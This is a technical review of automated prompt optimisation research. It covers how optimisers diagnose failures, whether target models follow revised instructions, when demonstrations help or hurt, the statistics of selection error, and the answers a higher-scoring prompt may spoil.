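Newer optimisers still misdiagnose failures. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that found that 4% of a model's outputs were truncated. It treated this as the main problem and trained the model to write shorter responses, and accuracy fell. Fixing every truncated output could have raised accuracy by at most four points, while training for brevity affected every response. The agent was changing weights instead of a prompt, but a prompt optimiser could make the same mistake.

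ImproveAnyTask now tests an uncertain cause before acting on it. If the agent suspects truncation, for example, it raises the length limit and reruns the failed examples. An example counts as recovered only if its answer becomes correct, so a longer answer that is still wrong does not count. The importance of problem p is

I(p) = sum over x of wₓ · rₓ

where x runs over the tested failures that the agent attributes to p, wₓ is the weight of x in the overall score, and rₓ is 1 if x recovers and 0 if it does not. The invented numbers below show how this can reverse a ranking by frequency. Every example has a weight of 1.

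| Suspected cause | Failures with this symptom | Correct after removing the cause | I(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is cut off | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer format is unclear | 6 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that counted symptoms would work on truncation first, but clarifying the format recovers five times as many answers as fixing truncation. In an experiment on six tasks, Yao and colleagues replaced this measure with a count of errors, and the average final score fell from 59.0% to 56.9%. When they removed the whole system for analysing errors, the score fell to 51.9%. Each figure is an average of two runs, so the two-point difference is less certain than the seven-point one.

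Prompt optimisers could use the same kind of test, since changing a length limit or clarifying a format requires no training. If performance recovers after the change, that does not prove that the agent has found the only cause. For instance, a longer limit might help by giving the model more room to check its work. But the recovery is better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because the result could have contradicted the diagnosis.

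### Naming the step that failed

People can check the answer to ABO's narrower question of which step went wrong, but a model may not find that question easier to answer. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that the models of the time struggled to locate even clear-cut mistakes in reasoning. When the models were given the correct location, their corrections improved performance on all five tasks. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first error even when they could see a correct solution.

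Long agent tasks pose a similar problem, because a bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even frontier models were very poor at finding the responsible step in Who&When, a benchmark for this task. It also describes a more accurate method, in which a model writes rules that a correct run should satisfy and then checks every step against them. ABO's counting problems are much shorter and use simple sums that GPT-4 could verify, so GPT-4 may have located errors in them better than these results suggest.

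Finding the step that failed may not be enough to fix it. *BenchTrace* (2026) separately scores whether an agent notices a failure, locates it and explains it. Agents that did all three correctly were significantly better at avoiding the failure afterwards, but correct location alone was associated with worse avoidance. ABO's optimiser likewise has to identify what is wrong with a step before it can break the step down usefully. When Llama-2-70B-chat added up the fruit incorrectly, GPT-4 replaced the sum with a running total. If GPT-4 had instead split the step into "write down the numbers" and "add them together", it would have targeted the right step, but Llama would still have had to do the same sum.

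Ma and colleagues report ABO's scores but not how often GPT-4 identified the right step. A direct test could measure step accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the probability that the model identifies the mistake step. The paper defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. For object counting, a program could label this step by checking each quantity and each addition, without relying on another model.

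An optimiser could reach high step accuracy by guessing. If 70% of failures came from the final sum, an optimiser that always named the sum would score 70% without reading any of the solutions. Researchers could test for this by taking a correct solution, changing the result of a randomly chosen step and letting the target continue from there. An optimiser that uses the evidence should name the altered step wherever it is, while one that relies on prior knowledge would still name the sum.

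A second experiment would test whether naming the step improves the prompt. It would compare four versions of ABO on new questions. All four would include a demonstration and use the same starting prompts, number of revisions and selection rule.

| Version | What the optimiser is told to do |
|---|---|
| Known step | Break down the step that the program has labelled as the mistake |
| Named step | Find the failing step and break it down, as in ABO |
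| Random step | Break down a step chosen at random |
| No errors | Write a new set of steps without seeing any failures |

If the known step gave much better prompts than the named step, the optimiser's weakness would be in finding the error. If the random step did just as well as the known one, ABO's gains would come from adding detail and selecting among prompts, regardless of whether the diagnosis was correct. The version without errors would show whether the optimiser needs to see failures.

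The labels need a check like the one in ImproveAnyTask. In the fruit example, researchers would replace the target's 10 with 11 and let the target finish. If the final answer became correct, the sum was a cause of the failure. If the target still answered 10, either something after the sum also went wrong or the answer did not depend on the target's written working.

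## Does the target do what the text says?

A correct diagnosis helps only if the target model follows the new prompt. For example, GPT-4 might correctly identify that Llama-2-70B-chat fails at long sums and write a prompt telling it to add the numbers one at a time, but Llama might still write the whole sum on one line. Ma and colleagues concluded that targets often fail in this way, which is why ABO includes a demonstration. Their evidence came from two experiments, one on the wording of revised prompts and one on whether targets followed a new instruction.

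### Useful content in poor wording

In the first experiment, Ma and colleagues switched from ProTeGi to resampling after one or two rounds. Resampling is meant to change only the wording of a revision, which helps separate the effect of its wording from that of its content. If ProTeGi had added useful content, the combined search should reach a higher score than resampling alone. If ProTeGi had also worded that content well, resampling should add little.

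The better of the two combined searches ended with higher scores than either method alone on most tasks, but resampling also raised scores notably above those of the revised prompts it started from. Ma and colleagues infer that GPT-4 usually failed to find suitable wording for useful content in one attempt.

Some of that rise would occur however good the original wording was, because a longer search tries more prompts and the charts show the highest test score. The comparison with ProTeGi's full search is fairer, although taking the better of two combined searches still gives the combined searches an advantage. Paraphrasing can also change the content slightly. In the paper's example, GPT-4 changed a request for "a concise explanation of the path taken" to "a simple summary of the travelled route". A target that only has to summarise may write out less of its working, which could affect its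 accuracy.

### Adding an instruction that a program can check

In the second experiment, GPT-4 inserted an instruction into ProTeGi's starting prompts and the prompts from its first four rounds, either to include the word "Alright" in the response or to repeat the input unchanged before answering. Neither instruction helps with the task, but a program can easily check whether the target obeyed.

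Ma and colleagues ran the prompts with and without the insertion on Navigate and object counting. They used three measures:

- The average following rate is the share of all runs in which the target obeyed the inserted instruction.
- The following-related format error rate covers only prompts that produced more format errors after the insertion. It is the share of these prompts with which the target obeyed the inserted instruction at least once.
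- The following-related error rate is the same share among prompts whose task score fell.

Llama-2-70B-chat's average instruction-following rate was below 50% in most rounds and tended to fall as ProTeGi's revisions accumulated. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was below 30% in most rounds, without a clear decline. Ma and colleagues suggest that Llama had more trouble following a new instruction when the prompt was already long or full of guidance.

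In one of their cases, a new instruction displaced an old one. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to decide whether a walk of 6 steps forward, 10 left, 8 left, 2 backward and 4 backward ends where it began. The prompt required the answer in a set format, {"answer": "A"} for yes or {"answer": "B"} for no. Without the insertion, the target correctly wrote {"answer": "B"}. With the insertion, it obeyed the new instruction but abandoned the required format. It began with "Alright" and explained in ordinary sentences that the answer was B.

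In another case, GPT-3.5-Turbo repeated the input as instructed and kept the format, but changed its answer from A to B. The original answer was right, because the walk goes seven steps out and seven steps back, but the paper's caption describes the new answer as correct.

Ma and colleagues conclude that new instructions significantly increase format errors, because both targets had high following-related format error rates. These rates cannot establish that, because they count a target as following an instruction even if it obeys only once. A target that obeys at random on only 5% of examples has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of obeying at least once in 50 examples, so its rate would be about 92% even if obeying had no effect on the format. A fair test would also measure how often the target obeys at least once among prompts whose format errors did not increase, and compare the two rates.

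The low following rates are also hard to interpret. In the paper's cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo normally gave only the formatted answer, which left no place for "Alright" or a repeated question. It may have failed to follow some of these requests because it was following the format instruction. ProTeGi's own revisions mostly concern how to do the task, and a target may follow those more often than an irrelevant request.

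### Showing compared with telling

ABO's scores collapsed without its demonstrations, but those demonstrations also contained steps missing from the instructions. In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) separated instructions from demonstrations more cleanly. They either left the instruction as "Let's think step by step" or optimised it with APE, ProTeGi, PromptAgent or OPRO. The target then answered the validation questions, and its correct answers, including the reasoning, became the pool of possible demonstrations.

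Wan and colleagues used several methods to choose three demonstrations per prompt. The simplest was to pick them at random. Random search tried 32 sets of three and kept the one with the highest validation score. Mutation also tested 32 sets, but it built later ones by swapping single demonstrations in the best set so far. Instruction optimisers were also limited to 32 prompt evaluations.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with ProTeGi as the instruction optimiser. The demonstrations come from mutation, except on MMLU, where they come from random search.

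| Target and benchmark | Neither optimised | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | 60.3 | 68.1 | 72.9 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.1 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BIG-Bench Hard | 75.1 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 65.8 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 72.3 |

Optimised demonstrations did better than optimised instructions in every row of the table. With three random demonstrations added, the ProTeGi prompts reached 70.8% for PaLM 2 on BIG-Bench Hard, still below the optimised demonstrations. Combining the two kinds of optimisation helped on BIG-Bench Hard but not on MMLU. The combined searches in the table had twice the budget, but Wan and colleagues also tried dividing a single budget of 32 evaluations between instructions and demonstrations. Every division they tried did better than using all 32 on either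 one.

The targets' responses help explain the result. On the sarcasm task, the search selected demonstrations that gave an answer without reasoning. The target then tended to answer directly too, although it was instructed to proceed in stages, and accuracy rose from 73% to 87%. On a task about dancers swapping partners, a demonstration that updated the pairs after each swap helped raise accuracy from 38% to 86%. Instruction optimisers often described equivalent steps in words, but this had less effect.

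Some optimised instructions worked partly because they contained examples. A ProTeGi prompt for ordering adjectives included example questions that the optimiser had apparently copied from its error analysis. The full prompt scored 84.5%, the copied examples alone scored 80.5%, and the prompt without them scored 71.0%.

These results support ABO's use of demonstrations, but demonstrations beat instructions by only 2.0 points with the strongest target, Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 9.9 points with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Instruction optimisers have also improved since 2024. GEPA revises only instructions, yet in tests by Agrawal and colleagues it beat MIPROv2, which can optimise both instructions and demonstrations.

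### When demonstrations hurt

Many current models are reasoning models, which learn in training to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether good demonstrations help five open reasoning models. As demonstrations for each question, they retrieved similar problems with detailed solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. One demonstration lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the losses were smaller, at 4–8% with three demonstrations.

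The models sometimes copied steps from a problem that only looked the same, and sometimes failed to adapt a useful strategy. In one case, the demonstration listed every pair of neighbours to rule out adjacent choices. The new problem was to choose chairs without choosing three in a row. Adjacent pairs were allowed, but the model wrongly ruled them out.

Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model turn the demonstration into advice. The model compares the demonstration's question with the new one, writes down which techniques carry over, and then solves the new question without seeing the demonstration. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34.0% to 48.0%. With an extra round of self-correction, a 7B reasoning model scored 12 points higher than when it answered directly.

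ABO's demonstrations differ because they show one fixed procedure for a narrow type of question. The model is meant to copy the steps, so the losses on competition problems may not carry over. But we can no longer assume that a demonstration will help a strong model. Similarly, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) mostly found no gain from eight retrieved examples, which seemed mainly to align the output format.

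Demonstrations still help some models with specialised tasks. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark of date and time questions, two examples of the right type raised Gemma 2 9B from 12.0% to 36.8%, and eight raised it to 41.4%. Better formatting did not account for all the gains on the benchmark. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) reports that worked examples raised the average ROC-AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, from 0.552 to 0.648. They also changed the reasoning, with Qwen3-8B mentioning neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases, compared with 13% when it was only told to reason step by step.

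Demonstrations can help one model and hurt another on the same test. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) compares five sets of demonstration conditions with no demonstrations. Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.8% without demonstrations and at least 87.0% with them. Llama-2-70B-chat, the model that ABO helped most, scored 79.1% without them and at most 74.3% with them. Its large gains from ABO therefore depended on what the demonstrations showed, and do not mean that it benefits from examples in general.

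### How well current models follow instructions

The strongest models now follow simple instructions about their output very reliably, so the kind of failure found in the insertion experiment has largely disappeared for them. Ma and colleagues modelled their two inserted instructions on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether the model followed each instruction, and frontier models now score close to 100% on it.

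Models often fail to follow a prompt that makes several precise demands. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on conversations with up to three format constraints, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. A model passes a task only if its final response meets all the constraints. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The tasks are possible, because when the benchmark was built, a strong model met every constraint of each task in at least one of eight responses.

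On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two, and 12.5% with three. The rate fell mainly because each added constraint was another one the model could miss, though individual constraints did not get much harder to meet. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

Xu and colleagues also tested requirements closer to those in an ordinary prompt, such as keeping to a role or writing for a particular audience, and the models met 90.6% of them. That rate may still be too low for a long procedure. ABO's best object-counting prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo has eleven steps. A target that followed each step 90.6% of the time, with independent failures, would complete all eleven only about a third of the time (0.906^11).

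Attaching each instruction to a particular part of the response may help. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) asked models to write documents with separate requirements for each section, such as writing one section in German. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96, Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88, and the small GPT-5 nano averaged 0.59. When the requirements applied to the whole response, GPT-5.5 fell to 0.71 and no model averaged more than 0.84. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the drop can't be attributed to scope alone. Still, ABO's numbered steps resemble the section requirements more than a list of general rules does.

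The number and order of instructions also affect how reliably a model follows them. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that compliance dropped for nearly all models when a prompt contained more than 15 constraints. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed earlier constraints more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models followed later ones more reliably. An optimiser that keeps adding rules can therefore make the target less likely to follow the existing ones, and the best place for a new rule depends on the target model.

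OpenAI's advice to developers has moved away from long procedures. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired outcome and letting the model choose an efficient way to reach it. The *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 reports that leaner prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests. It still recommends keeping examples that correct a measured weakness. ABO is supposed to use examples in this way.

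A model that follows instructions closely can also follow bad ones too closely. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra handles long instructions better than earlier models but is more sensitive to unclear or conflicting guidance, which may cause it to stop work early. A careless revision could therefore do more harm with such a target than with a model that ignores the revision.

### Instructions about how to reason

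ABO prescribes steps as well as an output, and the evidence suggests that models follow the steps less reliably. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes a test much like the insertion experiment, in which open reasoning models had to start their reasoning with a given sentence. Almost all failed. The two best, Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small, succeeded on slightly more than half of 198 GPQA questions. Some others put the sentence at the start of the final answer instead. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that many leading reasoning models appeared to follow instructions in their answers but often broke them in their reasoning.

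*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) identifies a type of failure in which the model correctly works out which instructions apply, then gives a response that does not follow them. Explaining the instruction more clearly in the prompt may not help in such a case, because the model has already understood it.

Some failures to follow instructions don't show in the output. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually, which a model could ignore and still produce the same text. ABO avoided much of this problem because its targets wrote their working in the answer, where GPT-4 could inspect it. If a target returns only a result and not its reasoning, the optimiser has no comparable way to find the step that failed.

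Models still find long procedures difficult even when they can see the steps. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) examines 50 failed attempts to apply the rules for medical coding and US federal sentencing. Some models chose the wrong branch early and then followed it consistently. Others stopped before checking that they had finished, or missed a required adjustment late on. A demonstration of one path through the manual would show a model how to follow that path, but not necessarily how to recognise when a case needs a different one.

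## Are the gains reliable?

Even when a target model follows its new prompt, its score may have risen only because the prompt happens to suit the few examples used to choose it.

### Selection error

A prompt's score on n examples has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error. If the prompt's true accuracy is p, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

Ma and colleagues had 50 examples per task for writing and choosing prompts. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25/50), or about 7 points. A single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of several scores is usually too high. If ten prompts are equally good and their scores are independent, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 11 points, above the true accuracy. This excess is called selection error, or the winner's curse.

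The scores are correlated because all ten prompts answer the same 50 examples. An easy set of examples raises every score without affecting which prompt wins. If the correlation is 0.5, the winner's expected excess is about 8 points, down from 11 for independent scores.

Prompts usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the part that is not:

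overstatement = (1 − h) · σ · κ, where σ² = s² + e² and h = s²/σ²

Here s is the spread of the prompts' true accuracies, e is the chance error that the prompts do not share, and κ is 1.54 for ten prompts. The table applies the formula to ten prompts with true accuracies near 50%, a spread of 3 points and independent errors.

| Examples | Winner's apparent lead over the average prompt | Real lead | Luck |
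|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 800 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

More examples shrink the apparent lead but increase the real one, because the search more often picks a prompt that is truly better.

### How certain ABO's gains are

ABO's scores come from separate test questions, so luck on the 50 development examples does not inflate them, but they are still subject to chance error. If two prompts have accuracies a and b on n test questions, and we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √( [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / n ). The table applies this formula to ABO's best results with Llama-2-70B-chat, compared with the best prompt optimisation.

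| Task | Test questions | Gain in points | Standard error | Gain divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 200 | 43.0 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| Navigate | 200 | 23.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Question selection | 200 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Sarcasm | 106 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.3 |

Chance alone produces a difference of two standard errors or more about once in 20 comparisons. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gain on object counting, but it could easily explain the gain on sarcasm.

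The independence assumption matters more for the smaller gains. On sarcasm, ABO got eight more questions right. The evidence for an improvement would be strong if it corrected eight answers and introduced no new errors, but weak if it corrected 28 and introduced 20. Ma and colleagues report only the totals, which would be the same in both cases.

ABO's baseline was also chosen by its test score, from searches some of which were already the best of three. With 106 questions and accuracy near 80%, the best of ten equally good prompts would score about 6 points above its true accuracy. If ABO's prompts were chosen the same way, both scores are inflated, and a gain of 7.5 points is weak evidence about which method is better.

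### How much of a validation gain is real

Hu and Tang measured selection error in prompt optimisers by scoring the chosen prompts on 600 examples that the search never used. In their main experiment, which they planned in writing beforehand, Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions and kept any revision that raised the score. With 16 examples for selection, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the 600 unused examples. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

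They also tested GEPA with a newer Qwen model as the target, on sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). These are the gains with 16 validation examples and 1,000 calls.

| Task | Gain on the validation examples | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation examples, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. Agrawal and colleagues measured GEPA's published gains on separate test sets, so none of this means that those gains are inflated.

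A larger validation set gives a more accurate score but not necessarily a better prompt. With 2,250 calls, GEPA's real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 validation examples and 19.0 with 256, probably because the smaller set left far more calls for searching. MIPROv2 benefited more from the larger set on the same task, gaining 11.4 points with 256 examples and 5.8 with 16. Complete runs did not improve under stricter rules for accepting a revision, such as requiring the winner to beat the old prompt again on the other half of the selection examples.

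Other work has found similar gaps. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation examples but only 5.2 on test examples. In a sentiment classification experiment in *SPLICE* (2026), the gain almost vanished. The chosen prompt scored 59.9% on the validation set, compared with 54.0% for the original, but on the test set it scored 56.3%, compared with 56.2% for the original.

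A gain can also shrink on new tasks and still be real. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to revise two prompts for an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. They used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing, and no topic appeared in more than one set. The reward, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks and by 0.079 on the test tasks (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). Two repeats of the whole optimisation gave test gains of 0.130 and 0.112.

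Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of answers to training questions, but memorisation is unlikely to have inflated the validation score, because the validation tasks covered different topics. The list did not help much even with the training questions, where the gain was only 0.090. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small set of tasks with noisy scores.

### Strong models and three kinds of headroom

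With strong models, there may be little for an optimiser to improve. *Compile as Hypothesis*, from November 2026, treats each optimised prompt as a hypothesis to test against the original, on the same examples and the same day. Same-day testing matters because online services change. One unchanged prompt's score on GPQA fell from about 87% to 65% within 48 hours, and a commercial gateway sent some requests for gpt-6 to a different model without notice.

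Most of the paper's experiments used qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model from Alibaba. GEPA changed the model's score on a financial analysis task by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's own search method, starting from the original prompt, changed the score by no more than 0.004 on any of the three business tasks.

The paper treats any change within 0.01 as noise, because repeating a prompt on the same day moved the score by up to 0.007. This allows for variation between runs but not for the choice of held-out examples, and the comparisons used only 20 of these by default. If two prompts gave different results on two of 20 right-or-wrong questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. These experiments are therefore good evidence against large gains but cannot rule out gains of a few points. *ESPO* reports that its optimiser beat GEPA by 4.8 points on average with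 Claude Sonnet 4.5, even when both started from a strong prompt, so the choice of optimiser can still matter for a capable model.

In some runs, the search made performance much worse. One version of the method in *Compile as Hypothesis* first edited the prompt according to a profile of the model's supposed weaknesses. On financial analysis, this version scored about 0.13 in three of five runs and about 0.57 in the other two, while the original prompt scored 0.67. The paper lists six scores for these five runs, but its reported average matches the last five. The version that started from the original prompt did not collapse in any of 12 runs. The paper attributes this stability to the structured format in which the method stores prompts, but both versions used that format, so the different starting point is a better explanation.

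The paper sorts the room for improvement, or headroom, into three kinds:

- Knowledge headroom exists when the model lacks the facts or abilities that the task requires. On GPQA, GEPA tried 28 revisions and accepted none.
- Physical headroom exists when the model runs out of space. With outputs limited to 150 tokens, all six approaches scored close to the minimum.
- Protocol headroom exists when the model could do the task but misunderstands the instructions or uses the wrong format.

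According to the paper, a better prompt helps only with protocol headroom. ABO's object-counting result does not fit neatly into any of the three categories, because the target model understood the task and could add but used an unreliable procedure. Procedures may need a separate category, at least for weaker models.

GEPA produced a large gain on financial analysis with gpt-6. The paper reports a gain of 0.14, but the scores beside that figure are 0.891 for the optimised prompt and 0.704 for the original, a difference of 0.19. The 0.14 figure matches another evaluation, in which the optimised prompt scored 0.844.

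Part of the gain came from the optimiser inferring some of the scoring rubric from feedback on failures and adding it to the prompt, including the required summary templates and a warning that violations score zero. Removing that section lowered the score from 0.844 to 0.809, so the paper attributes 0.035 of the gain to the rubric and about 0.105 to better instructions. This split is uncertain because the two scores for the unchanged prompt differ by 0.047, more than the effect of removing the section.

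### Predicting whether optimisation can work

An optimiser can improve a prompt only if it can tell good prompts from bad ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, show how to measure this. Suppose N prompts each answer one question M times, and V is the variance of their N average scores. Its expected value has two parts:

E[V] = (N − 1)/N² · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

Here pₙ is the probability that the target answers correctly with prompt n, and p̄ is the average of pₙ over all the prompts. The first part is variation among responses, because the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The second part is variation among prompts, the real difference in quality that the optimiser needs to detect.

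For two prompts that succeed 40% and 60% of the time, the variation between prompts is 0.010. With eight runs of each, the variation among responses is 0.015, so the noise is larger than the real variation between the prompts. With 32 runs of each, the noise falls to about 0.004.

Using more questions also reduces the noise, but it can reduce the real difference between prompts too. Suppose prompt A succeeds 80% of the time on one question and 20% on another, while prompt B does the opposite. Either question alone shows a clear difference, but both prompts average 50% over the two questions.

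Gao and colleagues found this pattern in AIME's mathematics problems, where different problems favoured different prompts. On IFBench, a prompt that helped with one instruction tended to help with others. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompts for Qwen3 4B. On IFBench, training on 64 examples raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%. On AIME, training on all 30 problems from 2024 raised accuracy on the 2025 problems only from 47.0% to 47.2%, and GEPA did no better.

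The p1 method trains only on the questions where results vary most between prompts. Using just two of the 30 AIME problems raised accuracy on the 2025 problems to 54.0%, but the result depended heavily on the choice of problems. Another highly ranked pair reached 50.1%, and training on one particular problem lowered accuracy to 45.0%. With the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, the best pair gained just over one point. On IFBench, where the full set already gave a clear signal, every smaller set tested did worse.

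Measuring the two kinds of variation before a long search could save a lot of computation, but the result applies only to the prompts in the sample. A reflective optimiser may find a prompt unlike any of them, as ABO did with its running count.

### Different models and different tasks

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports 141 optimisation runs with six optimisers and eight target models, including three runs for nearly every combination of the two. The team used 559 chess puzzles for optimisation and another 559 for testing. Every run started from the same one-sentence prompt asking for the best move. The table gives the average percentage of test puzzles solved, leaving out optimisers that never changed the prompt.

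| Target | Original prompt | Best optimiser | Worst optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | 23.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 | 28.9 |

Of the 47 combinations, 25 raised the average score and 16 lowered it. GEPA came first for four models but last for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the model that improved most. The "best optimiser" column also has some selection error because it gives the highest of up to six test results.

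Lesort and colleagues mark 14 of the gains as statistically significant. They did not correct for the number of tests, so chance alone would produce about two such results, but most of the 14 are probably real. The smallest gain is fewer than four extra puzzles, and it is much less certain than the gain of about 42 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

They then gave each selected prompt to other models. Scores rose in 31 of 49 cases and fell in 16. The prompt optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt for Jev, a weak model that chooses from a list of legal moves, raised the scores of all seven other models.

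Solving more puzzles did not clearly lead to better play either. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play up to ten moves per game against Stockfish, a strong chess program. The models' moves were slightly better on average with the optimised prompts, but the difference was not significant. With only 30 games per prompt, the test could have missed a modest improvement.

Gong and Wen looked for reasons why gains on one task fail to carry over to another. Besides step words and demonstrations, they studied many other kinds of edit, and four associations remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

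| Edit | Type of task | Associated change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 |
| Asking for a brief or simple answer | Logic | −8.3 |
| Adding redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential | −6.0 |
| Asking the target to monitor its reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 |

An optimiser that habitually makes one kind of edit may therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on the next. This fits the finding in *p1* that different questions favour different prompts. However, two of the associations are less general than they look. The loss in mathematics came mainly from one dataset, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K. The paper also describes its sequential results in one place as coming only from the dataset about joining last letters, but lists two datasets elsewhere.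 Gong and Wen found some similar patterns in 17,708 revisions by GEPA and TextGrad, another optimiser that uses written feedback.

### A minimum test for a claimed gain

A claimed improvement should at least appear when researchers test the original and optimised prompts on the same held-out test set, with the same version of the target model and at about the same time. They should report how many answers the new prompt corrected and how many it made wrong, with a confidence interval for the difference.

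The number of examples needed to detect a gain depends on its size. Suppose the two prompts give different results on 20% of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 150 questions for a gain of ten percentage points and about 620 for a gain of five. Hu and Tang suggest a smaller check that runs both prompts on 64 unused examples. This removes the average bias from selection, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points.

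Researchers should also run the whole optimisation at least three times and report every result, because one search may succeed where another collapses. If they claim that the prompt will work for other topics or models, they have to test it on those too.

To show that a particular optimiser caused a gain, researchers need to compare it with a simpler method. Lumer and colleagues removed the memorised answers from their best prompt and kept only general rules that a person could have written. On 100 test tasks, these rules achieved 57% of the full prompt's gain, and the difference between the two prompts was not significant.

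## What else changes when the score goes up?

A real gain in accuracy can come with a loss elsewhere. A side effect is a change in the target's behaviour that the optimisation score does not measure. The target may get questions wrong that it used to get right, which an average score does not show. It may stop meeting requirements that are stated in the prompt but not scored. Its general tendencies may also change, such as how readily it refuses requests.

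### Answers that the target used to get right

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *StraGo*, measure lost and gained answers with two rates:

adverse correction rate = answers that went from right to wrong / answers that were right before

beneficial correction rate = answers that went from wrong to right / answers that were wrong before

Suppose the target gets 60 of 100 questions right. A new prompt fixes 14 of the 40 wrong answers (a beneficial rate of 35%) and spoils 9 of the 60 right ones (an adverse rate of 15%), so accuracy rises to 65%. A prompt that fixed five answers and spoiled none would reach the same accuracy without taking away any correct answer that people had relied on.

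The more accurate the starting prompt, the more right answers a new prompt can spoil. If the starting accuracy is a, the new prompt improves on it only when the beneficial rate (the share of wrong answers it fixes) is more than a/(1 − a) times the adverse rate (the share of right answers it spoils). That factor is 1.5 at 60% accuracy and 3.5 at 78%. Wu and colleagues give an example from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. GPT-4 started at 77.8%. ProTeGi's prompt fixed 90 wrong answers, over a third of them, but spoiled 95 right ones, and accuracy fell to 77.4%.

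Zhou and Cheng report adverse and beneficial rates for their reflection strategies. The table gives both in per cent, with the adverse rate first. All four strategies kept the starting prompt on HotpotQA, so nothing changed there.

| What the optimiser saw | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench | GPQA | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 7.5 / 63.8 | 2.2 / 28.1 | 19.6 / 26.4 | 19.2 / 16.2 |
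| Balanced mix | 25.0 / 51.7 | 5.4 / 21.1 | 16.5 / 30.2 | 11.5 / 12.2 |
| No examples | 20.0 / 15.5 | 2.2 / 21.1 | 17.5 / 34.0 | 42.3 / 14.9 |
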